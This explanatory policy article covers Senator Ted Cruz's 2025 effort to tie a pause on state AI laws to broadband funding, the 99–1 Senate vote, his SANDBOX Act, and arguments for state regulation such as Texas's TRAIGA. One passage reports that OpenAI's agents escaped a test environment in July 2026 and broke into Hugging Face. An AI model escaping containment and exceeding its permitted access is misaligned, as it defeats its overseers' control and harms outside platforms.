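# Ted Cruz and the effort to override state AI laws

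## The 2025 proposal to pause state AI laws, and the 99–1 vote

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles much of the legislation on telecommunications, consumer protection and technology. The chairman has the most say in which bills get a hearing and a vote, and he publishes the text of the committee's part of big budget bills. In June 2025 Cruz used his part of such a bill to try to stop US states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. On July 1 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

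### Why a rule about AI ended up in a broadband programme

Federal law outranks state law in the United States, so Congress can override state laws on a subject by passing its own, which is called preemption. Usually a federal rule replaces the state rules, but the 2025 proposal contained no federal AI rule. It was a moratorium under which states would stop enforcing their AI laws while Congress worked out a national standard. Cruz wanted a national standard because he thought conflicting state rules would slow American companies in a race with China.

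An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by simple majority, and Republicans were already using it for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. Any senator can object to such a provision, and the presiding officer then rules with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. A bare ban on state AI laws neither spends nor raises money, so it was clearly open to this objection.

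Cruz therefore needed funding to attach the pause to, and he chose Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), the $42.45 billion federal programme of broadband grants to states. By June 2025 the Commerce Department had "obligated" all of the money, meaning it had legally committed it to states and territories. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explains, the states still needed federal approval before they could spend it on building networks. Much of the later dispute was about this gap between committing the money and approving its use.

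### From a ban to a condition

The House of Representatives passed its version on May 22. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the idea, reprints the clause in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). The clause would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Cruz kept that wording in his own drafts. It covered much more than chatbots. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision, so an insurer's pricing formula would seem to qualify.

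The House ban had no penalty and needed none, because it would have made the state laws unenforceable. It exempted laws that cleared obstacles to AI or sped up permits for it, reasonable cost-based fees, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted requirements under generally applicable laws, if the state held comparable non-AI systems to the same requirement. But "and" joined all the exemptions except the criminal one, so on a literal reading a general consumer protection law qualified only if its primary purpose was to help AI, and no consumer protection law has that purpose.

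Cruz released his own version on June 5; the full text is in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). He kept the ten-year term but made the ban a condition of BEAD funding. States that enforced AI laws could receive no further BEAD money, and the Commerce Department could "deobligate", or take back, grants it had already committed. Cruz added $500 million to the programme and let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. He removed the exemption for criminal penalties. In the exemption for generally applicable laws, he dropped the equal-treatment test and added the words "such as a body of common law", but kept the troublesome "and". According to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the ban was redesigned in anticipation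 that the House version would probably break the Byrd Rule.

The parliamentarian first cleared the provision on the weekend of June 21. That meant it would not face the 60-vote threshold, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium* (2025). A few days later she reopened her review because senators could not agree on how much broadband money the condition covered. Cruz had meanwhile renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and published a revised text on June 25 that he described as optional for states. On June 27 she cleared the provision again, on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to the Senate Democrats' account in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that "the issue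 is settled."

The version that went to the Senate floor still included a ten-year pause, but Cruz presented it as a condition for receiving a share of the $500 million. A state that took the new money and then enforced its AI laws could lose its older BEAD grant as well. Cruz's committee said a participating state could keep its "tech-neutral" laws, including those on privacy, child online safety and child sexual abuse material.

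Suppose a state has a $400 million BEAD grant, none of which has reached the companies that will lay the cable, and a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. If the federal government divided the new $500 million in proportion to existing grants, the state would get a little under $5 million.

- Under the House ban, the chatbot law is a dead letter for ten years whatever the state does, and the broadband money arrives regardless.
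- Under Cruz's June 5 draft, the state can go on enforcing the law, but it then gets no further BEAD money and the Commerce Department can take back the $400 million.
- Under the $500 million version, as Cruz read it, the state decides whether $5 million is worth ten years without its chatbot law. If it declines, nothing happens. If it accepts and later enforces the law anyway, it can lose the $5 million and the $400 million too.

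### $500 million or $42.45 billion

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, thought his reading of the revised text was wrong. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, she worked through the case of Utah, which had a $317 million grant and a chatbot disclosure law much like the imaginary one. The draft blocked obligations under "this section", which she read as the whole BEAD statute, not just the paragraph containing the new money. Utah had been allocated its grant but had not yet committed any of it to broadband companies. On her reading, doing so would count as a new obligation, so the whole $317 million would be frozen until Utah certified that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws, even if it never applied for the new fund. The same would apply to every other state, so by her account the $500 million fund, about 1.2% of the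 programme, would put conditions on the other $42 billion.

Cruz consistently replied that the fund was voluntary and that a state put its old money at risk only if it took the new money. Two lawyers outside Congress, Arnold and Bullock (2025), took a view closer to Cantwell's. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, they concluded that the plain text most likely applied to the existing BEAD money, though they were not certain, and they considered the problem still relevant to the bill as it stood on the afternoon of June 30.

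The last draft, an amendment by Cruz and Marsha Blackburn that the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, supported Cruz's position on this point better than the earlier text. Its bar on funding covers only the new appropriation, and the certification, the pause and the new power to take back grants over AI laws apply only to states that have received some of that money. Cantwell then changed her argument. She said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could refuse any plan that did not include the new money. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong".

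By the end, Cruz seems to have been right about what the text required, while Cantwell was predicting how Lutnick would use his power of approval. Lutnick had given her some reason for that prediction by writing on X that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", as StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reported. A voluntary fund averaging $10 million a state could not do that, since California or New York could turn the money down with little effect on their budgets. Perhaps Lutnick was overselling the bill. But it is hard to see how the provision could have been both optional in Cruz's sense and strong enough to stop most states from regulating.

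### The compromise with Blackburn

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had opposed the moratorium from the start. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a version that cut the pause from ten years to five. It explicitly let states keep enforcing laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also changed an "and" to an "or" in the list of exemptions, so a general law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt.

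However, the exemption covered only those generally applicable laws that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI systems, so as to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes. If a state sued a social media company under a child safety law because the company's recommendation algorithm fed harmful videos to teenagers, the company could argue that applying the law this way put an undue burden on its automated decision system, so the pause covered it. A judge would then have to decide how much burden was undue, and the amendment defined neither "undue" nor "disproportionate". It also didn't assign the burden of proof, although Cantwell assumed that states, school districts and parents would carry it.

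Critics called the wording vague and expected a wave of lawsuits, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the litigation might create its own patchwork of rules. That would have defeated the moratorium's purpose, at least for the companies that wanted uniform rules.

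Cantwell's best-known example was the robocall. Arkansas has banned telemarketers from using automatic dialling machines with recorded messages since 1981, and Louisiana, North Carolina and Oklahoma have related laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, she argues that these laws are not "generally applicable" because they treat a telemarketer who uses a machine differently from one who dials by hand. She concludes that the exemption would not protect them and that people would get more unwanted calls.

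This argument also assumes that a dialling machine counts as AI or an automated decision system. Cantwell said that it did, because it dials without a human. That is doubtful for a 1981 device that calls a list of numbers and plays a tape, and much more plausible for modern software that predicts whom to call and when. Cruz's side does not seem to have answered the example directly. The closest reply was the committee's assurance about tech-neutral laws, which does not help here because a law against automatic dialling singles out a technology. A state might have done better to argue that its robocall law was a law on unfair or deceptive practices, a category that the amendment named. But the amendment listed those categories as examples of generally applicable laws, so a court could still have asked whether the robocall law was general enough. A child safety law written specifically for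 chatbots would have had the same difficulty.

### The last two days

The deal lasted less than a day. On Monday, June 30, while the Senate worked through a long series of amendments, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed one to remove the moratorium altogether. That evening Blackburn withdrew her support for the compromise. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She did not think Congress could block the states from protecting people until it had passed preemptive federal laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. On the floor she added that governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members had raised concerns. She did not say what had changed since Sunday, and she did not explain why the deal fell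 apart when Politico asked her.

Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed "outside interests", including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender groups and "radical leftwing groups". His list leaves out most of the people who mattered in the moratorium's defeat. Democrats were always going to vote no, but the provision was in trouble because Republicans disliked it too, including Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, and 17 Republican governors.

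He then withdrew the amendment, saying that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's motion to strike by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual votes. Blackburn, now joined by Cantwell as a co-sponsor of the motion, asked for a recorded vote. Cruz gave no separate reason for voting yes, but he had just proposed that the motion pass. It removed the ten-year version, which he had already given up in his deal with Blackburn, so voting to keep that text would only have shown him losing.

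Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He had announced that weekend that he would not run again. He opposed the wider bill over its cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and voted against it hours later, so loyalty to the bill does not explain his vote on the moratorium. Neither StateScoop nor PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* gives his reasons.

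The 99–1 count is therefore a poor measure of Senate opinion. Once the sponsor had conceded, a Republican who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The numbers from before the deal are more informative. The Texas Tribune reported then that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to strike the provision and that its most ardent opponents were four Republicans, Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson. If every Democrat joined them, there would have been 51 votes to strike, a bare majority. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and a tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. But Susan Collins of Maine also backed the motion to strike in the end, according to the lawyers' blog Inside Privacy, so Cruz may have been a vote short even with Blackburn on his side. He could have won narrowly, but "easily" looks like an exaggeration.

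The House would have been another obstacle. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, and other members said they would not accept a final bill that contained the moratorium. The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so two switched votes would have defeated it.

By the early hours of July 1, only one senator would go on record for a ten-year pause without a federal standard. The Senate never voted on the five-year version or on preemption paired with federal rules. Blackburn's statement left room for overriding state laws once Congress had passed federal ones, and Cantwell said after the vote that senators could now work together on a national framework. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said his side would keep working for state preemption.

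## Cruz's case for one national rule and lighter regulation

Cruz kept arguing for preemption after the 99–1 vote. At a Politico conference in September 2025, MeriTalk reported, he asked for "one clear federal standard" and pointed to the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. In his view, Congress should set the rules for AI companies because they sell to customers in every state. He added that contradictory state rules would make compliance unworkable. Since at least 2024, he has also argued that countries fall behind when they regulate technology heavily, and that with AI this would mean losing to China.

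The complaint about contradictory state rules supports a national law, but that law could be strict. Cruz also wants it to be lenient, and his case for leniency relies on the comparison with other countries.

### One market and fifty rulebooks

Farlow writes in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* that Congress clearly had the constitutional power to impose the moratorium Cruz sought, but the Senate chose not to use it. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, was leaning towards preemption, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). He compared AI to agriculture, where he saw a general problem with every state passing different laws.

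The precedents are weaker support for Cruz's case. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* notes that Congress has overridden state rules in aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. But in those industries federal agencies enforce federal rules in place of the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the moratorium would block state AI laws when no federal AI law existed. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which supporters at Digital Liberty cite, is a closer match because it temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access without replacing them with a federal tax. But blocking a state's law on AI hiring tools leaves job applicants without that protection, which is a different kind of loss from tax revenue.

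The argument about costs has the most supporters. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told Cruz's committee that a patchwork of state laws gives more power to large companies with "armies of lawyers" (White, *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox*). The American Innovators Network, a lobby for startups, called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry" for companies with small budgets. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity took the same side in statements the Senate Commerce Committee collected in June 2025. But none of those statements estimates the cost or names two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

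Cruz's favourite example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which he says requires audits to make sure that algorithms meet diversity goals. MeriTalk describes the law more neutrally, as requiring companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems, in areas such as housing, hiring and health care, to prevent algorithmic discrimination and disclose how they use the systems in major decisions. Even Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, has asked Congress to preempt laws like his state's. In August 2025 Colorado legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, after businesses and local governments complained about the cost of complying.

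That is decent evidence that one state wrote an expensive law, but not that state laws conflict, since a startup operating only in Colorado would have had the same complaint. Cruz could have said more about Europe. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, thinks he has a stronger point there, because a growing company has to deal with 27 national sets of rules where no EU-wide policy exists. Fifty sets of state rules would probably hurt small American firms in the same way, though it is unclear how much they already do.

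### Europe and China

Cruz uses Europe mainly to argue for fewer rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and EU economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. He credits technology and the shale boom for the difference. He says Bill Clinton's "light touch" approach to the early internet let American companies grow, while Europe's demands for prior approval killed its tech industry.

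Cruz himself attributes part of the gap to shale oil and gas, which has nothing to do with internet rules. Kraus adds that most of the major EU tech regulations came long after the American giants had grown dominant, so they can't fully account for the difference. Clinton also intervened at times. His Justice Department sued Microsoft under antitrust law, and he signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). More recent evidence is more favorable to Cruz's case. In a 2025 survey that a trade association commissioned, 59% of small European tech businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% in the United States.

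On China, Cruz argues that the winner of the race will build its values into AI, and that a Chinese victory would spread surveillance and coercion. Even if he is right, whether a particular rule helps China depends on the rule. Kraus gives the example of Republican Senator Tom Cotton's proposed Chip Security Act, a regulation meant to keep China behind. It would require location tracking in advanced AI chips so that the government could better enforce export controls. A state law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots probably has no effect on the race, while a licence for training large models might have a big one. Cruz tends not to make such distinctions. In May 2025 he said the United States could not let regulation choke innovation, "even the supposedly benign kind".

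### Who gains from AI safety rules

Cruz had set out his view of AI safety regulation a year before the moratorium. In July 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, he was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which was about to vote on a batch of AI bills. In the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he argued that such bills come about because wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate how dangerous their products are. Their companies, he said, place former employees in Congress and the executive branch, where they write rules for "responsible" AI. The companies then applaud the rules, which protect them from smaller competitors and enrich consultants and contractors. Cruz called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls its own regulation.

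Cruz named no companies in the statement, so it is hard to check. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* shows that Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all backed his lighter approach in 2025, so large incumbents evidently see something to gain from light rules too. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, are not on the list, and Cruz may have had companies like them in mind.

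He also said that the existential dangers "are all theoretical" because nobody had ever seen such damage from AI. That was true, but it does little to settle whether to regulate AI beforehand, since regulation after an existential catastrophe would come too late. Cruz had earlier been more worried. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based nonprofit, was preparing advertisements about past warnings by conservatives, including Cruz, that AI could become superhuman and "go rogue", according to The Texas Tribune (2025). In 2026 he took up catastrophic risk again as a legislator.

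Cruz was willing to regulate narrower harms. He wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted", and his examples were cybersecurity vulnerabilities and fake explicit images of real people. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images when a victim notifies them. Kraus calls it the only major AI bill that Congress passed between ChatGPT's release and January 2026. Cruz was much more hostile to general precautions. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* reports that at a hearing in May 2025 he attacked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, and described government guidance on "best practices" as "out of Orwell".

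Cruz made his most detailed attack in a November 21, 2024 letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that European governments were trying to regulate AI inside the United States. He objected to the EU's AI Act, the UK's AI Safety Institute, a US-UK agreement on testing AI models, and guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the UK institute. Cruz said that GovAI had commented on US policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied in Washington, and that it should therefore have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. He asked the Justice Department for any records of its contacts with GovAI.

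GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would co-operate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The letter contains good evidence that GovAI is British and tries to influence American policy. But the registration law applies to people who act for a foreign principal, and Cruz didn't show that the British government directed GovAI's work or paid for most of it. The letter is muddled about who the foreign principal was. Cruz may have meant that it was GovAI itself, with its small American branch as the agent, which would be easier to argue.

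Much of the letter is about censorship. Cruz wrote that advocates of AI safety define risk as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, and that they want control over what people can say. This description fits some of his targets, including one of the NIST documents, which covers misinformation and hate speech. It fits the San Francisco conference poorly, since that was about how to test the most advanced models and what level of risk to accept.

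### The five pillars and the SANDBOX Act

On September 10, 2025, Cruz released a framework for federal AI law with five "pillars", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. To promote innovation, he would speed up permits for AI infrastructure, open federal data for training models and create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies test products for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules waived. To protect free speech, he would stop government censorship at home, counter it abroad and overhaul NIST's goals for AI. In the third pillar, on preemption, he would "clarify" federal standards and resist foreign regulation of Americans. The fourth covers AI scams and sexual deepfakes of children, and the fifth covers human dignity, including bioethics and opposition to "AI-driven eugenics". Cruz did not say what the federal standard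 would contain, and he had turned only the sandbox into a bill.

That bill, S. 2750 or the SANDBOX Act, would let companies ask for waivers of federal regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress ordered an agency to write (AGORA, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025). It would not let anyone waive an Act of Congress or a state law. For example, the Chamber of Commerce wants the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain why they denied credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires those explanations, so waiving the regulation alone would not remove the duty.

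Waivers would be more useful for vehicles, where many rules assume a human driver. Suppose a company builds a driverless delivery van without mirrors, and a federal safety standard requires mirrors. The company could apply for a waiver whatever its size, as long as it is American or will have an American base within 180 days of signing its agreement. Its application to OSTP would have to name the mirror rule and disclose any criminal convictions of its managers. It would also have to show at least one benefit, which could be helping consumers, creating jobs, expanding economic opportunity, advancing AI or making the company's own operations more efficient. Nearly any product would meet that requirement. The company would then have to explain why the benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks of unfair or deceptive practices and of harm to health, safety or consumers' property, and how it will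 reduce those risks.

OSTP would have 14 days to forward the application to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency responsible for the standard. The agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more.

- If it approves, the company gets its waiver once it has signed an agreement with OSTP and the agency on how to control the risks.
- If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the company can appeal to the director of OSTP. The director has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the agency's concerns, and can approve the waiver over the agency's refusal.
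- If it misses the deadline, OSTP must presume that it does not object, and may go ahead.

A company that appealed at once could have its van on the road, against the agency's advice, about seven months after applying if OSTP took 45 days to send the agreement. The agency head is also supposed to sign the agreement, and the bill has no provision for an agency head who loses the appeal and then won't sign.

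The waiver would cover only the federal mirror rule. The company would still need California's permit for driverless vehicles. Insurance Journal (2025) noted when Cruz introduced the bill that it contained no ban on state regulation. He presented it as the first step in his framework, but it would do nothing about the patchwork of state laws he complains of. It might even make federal regulation less uniform, since two competitors could be working under different rules.

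While the waiver lasted, the company would have to warn the public that the van was on trial and might not work as intended. It would also have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The bill doesn't define "consumer", so if the van hit a passing cyclist, the company might argue that it had no injury to report. The cyclist could still sue under state law.

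A waiver would last two years. The company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years, and OSTP would have to agree unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken its agreement and couldn't fix the breach. Each year OSTP would report to Congress on who received waivers, which rules it waived, and what benefits and harms followed. It would also send a list of rules to repeal or amend, and the Senate could approve those changes by simple majority. The programme would end 12 years after OSTP set it up.

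### Objections to the bill

Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, opposed the bill the day Cruz introduced it. Its *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* describes waivers as automatic if an agency does not act within 90 days. That slightly overstates the bill, under which OSTP "may" proceed but does not have to. Public Citizen did not mention another problem with a missed deadline. The company's agreement must address the risks listed in the agency's written decision, and an agency that missed the deadline would not have written one. OSTP could presumably add its own terms, but the bill does not require it to.

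J.B. Branch of Public Citizen also said that the bill "treats Americans as test subjects". The bill addresses this concern in part by providing for public warnings and reports of harm, and by preserving consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages. In a joint letter co-signed by Public Citizen, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025) replied that a notice on a website was not enough, and that agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts but not the people at risk. The coalition also called the bill "a moratorium by another name", which is wrong with regard to state laws. Branch also argued that AI companies worth trillions can hardly be suffering from regulation. That is a fair point about the giants, but it does not address the startups on whose behalf Cruz usually makes his case.

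Cruz answered the charge of recklessness by saying that sandboxes are ordinary, since more than fifty countries have tried them. Branch told the Revolving Door Project that these sandboxes usually cover very specific niche regulations. Cruz's own Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, mostly supports Branch's point, because the fifty countries it mentions used sandboxes for financial services. Its better precedent is Utah, which opened a sandbox to all industries in 2021. Texas has since set up an AI sandbox.

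The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, was more worried about favouritism. Its *Tech Oversight Project Calls Out Big Tech Giveaways in Cruz AI Bill* (2025) predicts that chief executives who donate to Trump will get waivers that startups don't, and that OSTP, a White House office, will overrule independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bill contains some protection against this, since OSTP would have to publish its criteria after public comment, explain in writing why it overruled an agency, and name every recipient in its yearly report. But OSTP's director could apply for a waiver himself, and if an agency refused, he would decide whether his own statement had met its objections, which is hard to see as an independent check. The Abundance Institute, which supports the bill, praised it because it "flips the burden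 onto regulators", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, so the two sides agree to some extent about what the bill would do.

The Tech Oversight Project also worried that waivers could weaken COPPA. The worry seems justified, because the law works largely through an FTC regulation, which OSTP could waive even though it could not waive COPPA itself. A company seeking a waiver would first have to show how it would deal with the risks.

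Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, attacked the bill from the right. His American Thinker op-ed, *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025), accuses Congress of giving "Big Tech CEOs free rein" to escape any rule they find burdensome. But companies would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks and keep to a written agreement. Cruz said at the September hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still follow the same laws as everyone else, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026). That is true of Acts of Congress, state laws and lawsuits, but a company would be exempt from the rule it had asked to have waived.

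As of May 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was still its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it, according to wtfvote.us' *SANDBOX Act* (2025). Cruz chaired that committee, so Democrats could not have kept the bill off the agenda. Opponents still took it seriously in September, when the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* appeared. By then the CLARITY Act, a digital assets bill, included a separate AI sandbox for financial firms, and 78 organisations had asked the Senate to remove that sandbox, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the SANDBOX Act before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and Cruz would have to reintroduce it.

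## The case for state laws, and the example of Texas

On June 22, 2025, while Cruz was trying to get his moratorium through the Senate, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), a state AI law that the moratorium would have largely blocked. A Republican legislature had passed it by large majorities. Some of the Texans who then objected to Cruz's plan were also Republicans, and they shared some of their reasons with Democrats and consumer groups elsewhere.

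### Speed

Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, said after the 99–1 vote that state legislators are "closest to our citizens and respond more quickly than the federal government", according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*. She seems right about the speed. Texas banned AI deepfakes in elections in 2019, as Public Citizen points out, six years before Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Even John Cornyn, the other Republican senator from Texas, doubted that Congress could write a law that would "keep up with the evolving technology". He was urging caution about federal regulation, but his doubt is also a reason not to make the states wait for Congress.

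Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune that new problems would probably come up during the ten years and that states should be able to respond. A big one came up a year later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August 4, a group of state attorneys general had told OpenAI in a letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) that it had failed to check that the environment was isolated. Alabama opened an investigation the same month. Its Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, said in a statement from the Alabama Attorney General's Office that people's worst fears about AI "are not just theoretical". In 2024, Cruz had dismissed existential dangers as "all theoretical".

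Cruz's best reply to the argument about speed is that Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then had to postpone it. He can also argue that Alabama did not need an AI law, because Marshall was investigating under the state's ordinary consumer protection laws.

### Remedies

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said blocking the states while the federal government does nothing amounts to deciding to "prioritize innovation over everything else". State Senator Angela Paxton, a Texas Republican, said her state would be unable to enforce protections against AI-generated child pornography.

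Cruz's side replied that states could keep their technology-neutral laws, and the actions of attorneys general since then suggest that those laws cover a lot. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) describes attorneys general using consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI companies. Texas used an existing law this way before it had TRAIGA. In 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The company had to disclose how it measured its product's accuracy and stop misrepresenting what the product could do.

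So "no remedy" is too strong, provided the general laws stay in force. The early drafts of the moratorium put that in doubt, and the compromise with Blackburn protected general laws only where they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Paxton's suit against OpenAI, filed on October 23, 2026, shows how much could depend on those words. It relies on the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a Texas law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). Paxton wants the court to keep minors in Texas off ChatGPT, and to forbid OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has reviewed it. Nothing in TRAIGA is nearly that burdensome. If the five-year pause had been in force, OpenAI would surely have argued that it barred at least the second demand.

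Cruz can also use the suit to argue for a national rule. In it, one elected state official is asking a county court to control when a company can release its models in the second-largest state. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, adds that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate, and that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot Grok. That doesn't make the case against OpenAI wrong, but it is the kind of uneven enforcement that a national rule is supposed to prevent. A federal law that preempted only AI-specific state laws would not prevent it.

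### Conservative objections

Angela Paxton called the moratorium "federal overreach". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made the traditional conservative argument that states are laboratories, where legislators can test a rule before Congress copies it. A ten-year pause would stop these experiments and leave Congress with less evidence when it writes the national standard.

The funding condition made this worse for people who dislike Washington using grants to control states. Under that pressure, Abbott was prepared to shelve the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which the Texas Senate had just passed unanimously. In the message he filed with the act, he said he was signing it because it was unclear what the final federal law would be. If that law did prohibit states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct state agencies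 to do what was necessary to protect federal funding.

Cruz answers the case for state laws with a constitutional argument based on the Commerce Clause, and his side adds a political argument about California. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said "we don't want California to set the rules for AI across the country", according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. The argument is that a Texas company that sells nationally has to follow California's rules, which Texans had no vote on. This is a serious argument for a conservative, and it makes preemption a trade in which Texas gives up its own AI law to be free of California's.

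Texas Republicans disagreed about the moratorium. Cornyn was "concerned" about what would happen to TRAIGA. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican state representative who wrote the law, told Cornyn and Cruz's staff that he opposed the moratorium. State Representative Brian Harrison took the other side, warning that a "hyper regulatory" approach could cost the country its lead over China. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton did not sign the May 2025 letter to Congress in which 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium.

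### How TRAIGA got smaller

Capriglione's first version looked much more like the Colorado law that Cruz attacks. An early draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, was about "high-risk" systems and "consequential" decisions, such as those with a material legal effect on someone. According to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the bill he filed in December 2024 would have required developers, distributors and users of AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination and called for impact assessments of high-risk systems.

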